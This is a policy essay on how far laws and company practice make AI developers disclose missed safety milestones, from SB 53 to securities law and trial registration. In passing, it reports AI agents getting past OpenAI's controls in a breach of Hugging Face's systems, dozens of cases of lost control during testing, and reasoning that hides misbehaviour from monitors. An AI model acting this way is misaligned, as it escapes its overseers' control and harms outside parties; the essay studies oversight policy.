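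Everyone outside Anthropic learned the details of the pre-training delay at the same time, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Training had been due to start in November, so management may have known about the delay before the new shareholders bought in. Amodei's "recently" is too vague to show whether it did. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day the news came out, though ABC News gave no reason for the rise.

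Some readers questioned whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose it if the public statement were a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders cannot check whether the delay was real without seeing how Anthropic uses its computers.

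Even if Amodei described the delay accurately, his account differs from the report that Senkov's agent promises, because that report leaves the decision to the principal. Anthropic had already decided to wait, and so had OpenAI when it announced its pauses in August. Investors learned at the same time that a safeguard was missing and that management was dealing with it. A developer that intended to continue without the safeguard would have had more reason to keep quiet.

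### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

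The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR's evaluators, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whose account is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what staff share with outsiders, even with trusted evaluators. But the dismissals came just over three weeks after OpenAI published a procedure that lets any employee flag a case for disclosure. Staff who believe the researchers' account may now hesitate to flag a case or to speak frankly to an evaluator. If so, bad news will be less likely to reach outsiders even if OpenAI follows its procedure exactly.

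### Why well-funded developers published bad news

Legal duty explains little of this record. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Critics have alleged breaches of California's law, SB 53, but no one seems to have identified a law that required OpenAI to publish its models' notes to themselves, or Anthropic to admit that a prototype lacked physical security. The European code that OpenAI signed does set deadlines for reporting some serious incidents, so it may have influenced how OpenAI handled incidents that harmed others.

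The likelihood of discovery better explains the timing. Hugging Face was bound to investigate a breach of its own systems, and researchers had already exposed the activity on the German forum by the time OpenAI promised its framework. Outside evaluators also see more than they used to. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found new weaknesses. METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October, the day after Anthropic retired its Constitution goal, though the timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to that of its own employees.

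But outsiders would probably never have found most of what OpenAI published in September and October, such as notes that a model wrote during training. Reputation seems more important here. After being accused of hiding one incident, the company could show that it was open by publishing many others, most of them less serious. It could still choose which ones to publish because, as Forlini points out, the framework is voluntary and leaves OpenAI free to conceal particular cases.

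Openness also helps a company hire. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become interested in a practice after a few candidates cite it when turning them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates cite such practices to fit in. He also argues that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that outside pressure occasionally leaves it no choice. Amodei benefits most if his account is true, but it offers a reason to publish bad news that has nothing to do with investors.

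Both companies also support some regulation, and their bad news helps the case for it. Chen told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the laws Amodei proposed when announcing the delay would limit how fast companies develop AI. Such laws would help a company that wants to slow down without losing ground to its rivals.

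A company seeking regulation has more reason to publish evidence that AI models in general misbehave, which supports regulating the whole industry, than to admit that it missed its own deadline, which mainly embarrasses the company. The record has far more reports of misbehavior than of missed deadlines. That fits this motive, but the record would look similar if developers simply had few dated goals to miss.

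Senkov's model can fit some of these reports if the principal is taken to grant permission as well as funding. After July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a real prospect of new restrictions, and the model predicts that an agent will promise to report bad news to a principal that might otherwise refuse. But that prospect cannot easily explain OpenAI's admission in May or the doubts that Anthropic published the same month, which came before the Hugging Face breach. Extending the model to cover any political pressure would also make it very hard to disprove.

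The prediction that well-funded developers report only good news is wrong if taken literally, but a narrower version has held up better. No developer in these cases is known to have told investors about a missing safeguard while the investors could still have used the news to stop a project that management wanted to continue.

### Misses that nobody can count

No one can calculate what share of missed milestones developers disclose, because unreported misses cannot be counted. Anthropic's count of five goals met out of seven covers only the goals it chose to publish, in a redacted roadmap.

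Counts of incidents have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on recent models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more of them because it published more, rather than because its models misbehaved more often. Companies that took part in an assessment by METR in February and March 2026 shared two further incidents anonymously, which shows that developers will tell an evaluator things they do not want to publish under their own names. METR says it cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

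Longer reports do not remove this uncertainty. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) points to Amodei's admission in his September essay that, although Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

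## What the law already requires developers to report

A law can take some of that choice away from developers. California's frontier AI safety law took effect in January 2026, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the European Union can now fine companies under its AI Act. Securities law also limits what a company may leave out when it speaks to investors. Most of these rules apply to incidents, model releases or false statements, and a missed safety milestone may involve none of them.

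Suppose a developer has promised to monitor all internal use of its most capable model by 1 September, but the monitoring system is not ready on that date. Staff keep using the model, and nothing goes wrong. Whom does the developer have to tell, and by when?

### California: a duty to keep the promise, not to admit breaking it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which is a safety framework with legal force. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but none of the ten requires a date.

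If the monitoring goal is in the framework, the developer breaks the law by missing it. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell anyone it missed the goal. It only forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer may stay silent but may not lie, as in the unraveling argument.

If a developer postpones a goal in writing and the change is a material modification of its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires more disclosure from that developer than from one that lets the date pass.

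Three other parts of the law could still reveal the miss. The first is the transparency report that a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must summarise in it their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework, but they need not list steps they failed to take. Developers don't have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company.

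Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. This duty comes closest to covering the example, because an honest assessment in September ought to mention the missing monitoring. But the summary is confidential, and the office has no power to halt the developer's work. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and staff reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention sharing these summaries.

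Some employees may report a missed milestone even when the company does not have to. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, which includes breaching its framework. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer on the monitoring team uses it to report a missed date, the board should hear within about three months. The act does not list outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, although other whistleblower laws may apply.

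The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A fine of that size would not deter the $47 million startup from hiding its missing prototype, even if the state always found out.

### Why incident deadlines do not help

SB 53's strictest deadlines apply to critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days from discovering one to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act defines four kinds of incident:

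- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

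A late monitoring system fits none of these definitions. Even the Hugging Face breach is hard to classify, because it is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. Only the last definition might apply, and lawyers could argue over whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely got past its controls.

The 15-day period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors poorly discovers fewer incidents, so it has less to report. In the example, the missed milestone itself makes the developer less likely to discover a reportable incident.

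### New York: faster reports and room for new rules

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The revision brought it close to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

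The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses California's four definitions of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision about whether one has. The developer in the example would still have no incident to report.

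New York requires somewhat more detail about plans. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's need only describe how the company approaches it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, and it can share the summaries with other government bodies, including the Attorney General.

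The act lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. This may be the most useful provision for missed milestones, since the office could perhaps use it to require notice of them without new legislation. The office has not yet made any rules under it. The act's examples are more modest, such as further information after an incident, so a developer might challenge an entirely new duty in court.

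### Illinois: an auditor who must describe deviations

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states.

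The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met the act's requirements, including the duty to comply with its own framework. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation, explain it and give the developer's reasons. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

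This would cover the late monitoring system if the goal was part of the framework and the auditor considered the lapse material. Of the three state laws, only Illinois' would routinely make such a miss public. The Illinois law also addresses the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. Everyone will know an audit was due, and the company has to publish the findings, good or bad.

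But the public will learn of missed milestones late. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If an audit covering 2028 took until March 2029, a milestone missed in January 2028 could stay out of public view until April 2029, long after the company had released the model and probably its successor. Publication would help customers and officials judge the company's promises, but it would rarely come in time for anyone to stop the project.

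The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has some reason to consider a lapse immaterial. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits measure companies against their own standards. A company that postpones a milestone before it is due has therefore not deviated from those standards.

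### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

A complaint by the Midas Project is the best test so far of SB 53, a law that relies on promises developers write themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September that the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53. The framework covers cyber offense; chemical, nuclear and similar weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes risk tiers, from 1 to 3, for how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

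OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had published the results. It added that the newer document shows how those practices align with specific legal requirements.

That reply is fairly convincing for cyber offense. The description of Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knew that Astra was Critical could work out its tier. The reply is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the framework does not assess that risk. A tier would have been informative here because Tier 2 includes the ability to reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor a model's written reasoning. OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about potential misbehavior than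 before.

OpenAI's wording gives it some defense. The company commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But the same document also contains firmer statements that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

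These statements put OpenAI in an awkward position. If it assessed loss of control under its framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment and its results when it released each model. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its framework or described its practice inaccurately. OpenAI could answer that it published the substance elsewhere, or that an assessment was not practicable. The complaint is weakest on harmful manipulation, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it. No court is known to have ruled on these questions.

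If the Midas Project is right, the missing assessments are missed milestones, because they were due before each release. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to announce that it had missed them. An outside group noticed because the law requires a public document with each release, and readers could see what it lacked. Outsiders could not have discovered a missed milestone for the internal monitoring system in the example in this way.

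An earlier dispute shows how much depends on a commitment's wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Developers will seldom have to report breaking a commitment if they can interpret it themselves when it comes due.

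### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules and that the law only makes them follow through. That gives a cautious company a reason to choose easy rules. A developer might set itself 40 dated goals and usually miss ten of them. If all 40 are in its framework and each miss is a separate violation, it risks up to $10 million in penalties in California, and up to $28 million each in New York and Illinois. If it describes the same goals as aspirations, or puts them in another document, it risks much less.

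OpenAI's two frameworks fit this pattern. The company designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Separating them may limit which promises the state can enforce, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them. OpenAI says it keeps the documents separate because they use different definitions and the legal one depends on computing thresholds.

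Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the decision, since the company gave other reasons and a $1 million fine would be trivial compared with the cost of a pause. In October, Anthropic also added two goals with target dates to its non-binding roadmap.

The law has also pushed in the other direction. It obliges companies to address internal use and loss of control, and OpenAI's legally required framework covers loss of control in a way that its voluntary one apparently does not. The journalist Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards. So far the law seems to have influenced how and where companies write their promises more than how many they make.

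How vague a framework is allowed to be is a central question, because a state that accepted phrases such as "where appropriate" without explanation would find few violations. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

### What California learned by suing

General laws can reach further than SB 53. On 29 September 2026, California subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

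The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. These allegations concern missing safeguards as much as the breach. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would matter far more to the company than a $1 million fine.

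The complaint also suggests that the existing reporting rules missed many incidents. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may rest on different definitions, and no court has tested the state's account. Still, the larger figure emerged from an investigation after a serious breach, not from a regular report.

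Even then, California says it struggled to get details. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A regulator that relies on subpoenas to find out about missed safeguards has to know what to ask for.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of missed milestones. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such risk. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

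The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the Commission is therefore a principal with real power, but only over developers that want to sell in Europe.

The EU AI Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

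Under that chapter, a company must review its safety framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think something has materially undermined its compliance. The review must record each time the company did not follow the framework, and why. If the problem could recur, the company also needs a plan to fix it. If its framework included the goal, the developer in the example would have to record that its monitoring was late and why. The Commission's AI Office can ask for that record.

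Officials could learn the news sooner under other parts of the code. A company has five business days to give the AI Office an updated framework, so officials would learn of a moved date faster than California's 30-day rule requires. By the time it releases a model, the company must also send a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and it must update that report if something materially undermines the explanation. A missing monitoring system would require an update if the explanation had relied on it.

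The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and do not cover a missed milestone that causes no such incident. Most of these duties may also not apply to a model that a company never offers in Europe, even if its staff use it every day. The public sees much less than the AI Office does. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

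### No federal equivalent

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the voluntary White House accord, the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The federal review of models before release is also voluntary. A developer that misses a safety milestone therefore has no general duty to tell the federal government.

Federal agencies can still investigate. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so making a false claim about a safeguard is much riskier for a developer than saying nothing about a late one.

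### What investors have a right to know

The state safety laws protect the public from physical harm and large-scale damage. SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of damage. Investors have to rely on securities law, where the test is whether a fact is material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect.

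The late monitoring system is probably not material if it costs little and delays nothing, but it could be material if it holds up a model that the company expects to earn billions. The law thus supports the prediction that investors hear about missed safety milestones mainly when revenue is at stake. Danger to outsiders is material only through its effects on the company, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

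Companies need not disclose even material facts at once. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a company that stored high-sulfur fuel oil and had not discussed with investors an international shipping rule that was about to reduce demand for it. The company's share price fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were giving up storage space. An investor sued, arguing that regulations had required the company to disclose the threat in its filings.

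The court held unanimously that silence alone, or a "pure omission", does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule on which the investor relied, but that a half-truth does. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission by telling the parents nothing, and tells a half-truth by saying only that they had dessert. Investors can therefore sue under this rule if a company's silence makes something it did say misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, can still act against a company that leaves required information out of a filing.

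A developer's exposure to investor lawsuits depends largely on what it has already said. If it never mentioned the monitoring system, investors would have difficulty suing over its silence. If it told them in October that it had met all its safety commitments, the statement would be false. A statement that it "continues to expand monitoring" might be a half-truth if the system did not exist. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to say little about safety, as does a law that enforces promises they write themselves.

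A published goal is harder to judge, because a statement such as "We aim to monitor all internal use by 1 September" may have been honest when it was made in March. US law has no general duty to update investors, and federal courts disagree about whether a company ever has to update a statement that was true when made. Courts that accept such a duty usually keep it narrow. An investor who relied on the old date may therefore have no claim.

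### Private and listed companies

The anti-fraud rules also apply to sales of shares in private companies, but a private company does not have to publish regular financial reports. Its investors receive the information they have negotiated for, as in Senkov's model. A large investor may have a contractual right to see internal reports, while an employee with a few shares may learn almost nothing.

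A listed company must publish periodic reports that discuss material risks and known trends likely to affect its business. It must also report certain events within days. For example, it must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. A missed safety milestone is not one of these events, so the company can usually wait until its next periodic report to disclose it, and must do so then only if it is material.

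A warning that something could go wrong can be misleading if it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors continue a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had told them that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had already discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. By the same reasoning, a developer should not warn that its safeguards "could" be late if it knows they are.

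Listing also makes it harder for a developer to tell investors about a missed milestone in confidence. A private developer can tell only its main backer. A listed company generally may not give material news to selected investors before everyone else, so it may have to tell either the whole market or no investor. Both can still tell their boards privately.

Whether a delay is material also depends on its size relative to the company's business. A six-week delay to a new model is more likely to be material for a company that sells little besides AI than for Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. The same missed safeguard could therefore require disclosure at one developer and not at another, even if it exposed the public to the same danger.

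### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic faced a stricter standard when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company making an initial public offering must file a registration statement, consisting mainly of the prospectus, that includes all the material facts the rules require. Buyers can sue over a pure omission of a required fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies usually have for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering.

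Courts judge the document by the facts on the day it took effect, so it matters whether management decided on the training delay before or after the sale. Amodei's essay left this unclear. The prospectus could not have included a delay decided on after the sale. If management decided before the sale, investors could ask whether a delay of at least six weeks was material, and whether any warning about possible delays should have disclosed that management had already decided on one.

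Buyers would have had little to gain from such a suit at the time, because damages depend on the shares' value falling below the price the buyer paid, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the news. Those who sold just before the announcement might have a grievance instead. They would have to rely on the ordinary anti-fraud rule and point to a half-truth, since *Macquarie* rules out a claim based on silence alone.

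The case also shows why securities law is a poor substitute for a safety reporting rule. Securities law compensates investors for financial losses, and a missed safeguard may not cause any. If investors welcome a decision to train or release a model without the safeguard, shareholders have no loss to sue over, however great the risk to everyone else.

### Which duties cover a missed milestone

The table applies each duty to a missed milestone that has not led to an incident.

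| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Is a missed milestone covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Material change to the framework | Public | 30 days | Only if the developer rewrites the milestone |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | By release | Only if it affects the assessments or steps described |
| California, SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Only if the assessment mentions it |
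| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority in an emergency | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same four triggers as California | Public or state office | As in California, but 72 hours for most incidents | As in California, unless the office adds a rule |
| Illinois (from 2028) | Yearly audit | Public, state agency and Attorney General | 30 days after the company receives the audit report | Yes, if it is a material deviation from the framework |
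| EU AI Act and code of practice | Review of the framework | AI Office, on request | At least every 12 months | Yes, if it breaches the framework |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | AI Office | Two to 15 days | No |
| US securities law, listed company | Periodic report or share offering | All investors | Date of the filing | Only if it is material and the rules require it, or silence would mislead |
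| US securities law, private company | Sale of shares | Buyers | Time of the sale | Only if it is material and silence would make a statement misleading |

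## What a mandatory rule would have to contain, and the case against it

Few existing laws cover a missed safety milestone, and nobody has yet seen how a rule written for one would work. The closest well-studied case is clinical trials. Like an AI developer, an organisation that runs a trial sees the result before anyone else and may prefer to withhold a bad one. US law requires many of these organisations to register their trials and post the results by a set date.

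### Registering outcomes in advance

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, such as deaths or heart attacks, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

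None of the earlier teams had registered its trial before publishing, whereas all of the later ones had. To register, a team states on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov which outcome will count as the main one. A team that hasn't done this can measure many outcomes and present the best one as the main one. If a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, it has about a 22% chance of appearing to help with at least one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so almost half might have reported success if their teams had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

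Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. Drug companies had contributed to nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes any extra benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop.

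Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that studies registered in advance reported positive results no less often than other studies. Registration may do little unless somebody compares the published result with the registered one. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) made this comparison for late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them.

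### A duty that many sponsors ignore

A 2007 US law requires the sponsor of a covered trial to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neuropsychiatric drugs before and after this law applied. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and for all 41 later ones. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. Only six later trials lacked a positive result, and all six appeared in a journal, one with a misleading interpretation.

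All of these trials supported applications to the FDA, which could refuse to approve the drug. Sponsors in general comply much less. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 trials (63.8%) and had done so on time for 1,722 (40.9%). The share posted on time had not improved for more than a year. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

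The latest official figure is only a little better. According to the FDA, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers have no results on the site. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, but it seldom comes close. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows no fine for any of the eight. The advocacy group UAEM petitioned the agency to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year (FDA, 2024), more than it has sent in total since 2013. Persuasion alone has not achieved much either. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that the group pressed 39 lagging sponsors to post their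 results, and their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months.

People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, say the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. A rule for AI should allow for both explanations by making a named officer responsible for each report and penalizing failure to report.

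### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its measure of success after seeing the results can mislead people just as a trial team can. A deadline that nobody enforces will probably not work any better in AI than it has in clinical trials. A regulator of frontier AI would have an easier task than the FDA in one respect, because it would oversee a handful of large companies instead of thousands of sponsors.

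The differences mostly make the task harder. A trial involves hospitals and patients over months or years, so it is hard to hide. A developer can test a model privately, and could register the test only after the model had passed. Heart trials also share outcomes such as death and heart attack, while every developer writes its own milestones. Many medical journals refuse to publish unregistered trials, which gives researchers a strong reason to register, but AI developers don't need a journal's approval to train or release a model.

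The trial rules would also be too slow for AI. The law passed in 2007, but sponsors disputed which trials it covered until the government published detailed rules in late 2016. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018. Sponsors still have a year to post a result, whereas OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating.

The trial law also exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest trials in people. An AI rule that applied only from public release would similarly leave out training and internal use, when a missing safeguard may already be dangerous.

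### What the developer would have to file

The previous section's example was a developer that promised to monitor all internal use of its most capable model by 1 September but did not. A rule that addressed the failures described so far would require four things of that developer.

A mandatory rule would first have to require developers to register each milestone before work on it begins, with a date, a standard for judging success and the name of the officer responsible. An assessor can check a standard like "monitor all internal use" but not one like "expand monitoring". If a safeguard is due only when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer would register the dates on which it will test for the threshold, so that outsiders know when to expect a result.

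The developer would also have to report on 1 September, or within a few days, whether it had met the milestone, even if nothing had changed since its last report. Anthropic took 19 days to say that it had broadly achieved two of its goals, and until then outsiders could not tell success from failure. If the developer files nothing, the regulator should treat the milestone as missed. Outsiders would then not have to rely on the unraveling argument to interpret silence as bad news.

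Third, the rule would have to require the developer to record every test it begins, including those it abandons. Suppose a monitoring system has a 30% chance of passing a test. If the developer can try five times and report only the best attempt, it has an 83% chance of reporting a pass. If the record covered only completed tests, the developer could stop any test that was going badly and leave it out.

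Finally, the developer would have to give notice of any change to a milestone before the old date, and explain the change. The original entry should remain visible, and a report should still be due on the original date. Otherwise the developer could avoid ever reporting a miss by postponing the milestone each time. It could still move the date to December, but on 1 September it would have to say that the monitoring was not ready.

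### Outside verification

The developer could lie in these filings, so somebody has to check them. The Illinois audits will do this once a year. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies allow more continuous checks by giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could compare the register with what staff are doing, and would probably notice in August that the monitoring system was running late.

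According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's model for this is bank supervision. But supervisors who stay too long with one bank can be captured, meaning that they come to see things as the bank does. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office criticised a federal bank regulator for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff, and perhaps hope to work there, would face the same pressure to adopt the developer's view.

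Agencies can also weaken their own on-site supervision. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct bank examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than problems with process and documentation. A late safeguard can easily look like a process problem if the delay has not yet caused harm. An AI rule should therefore require evaluators to report any missed milestone, however minor it seems.

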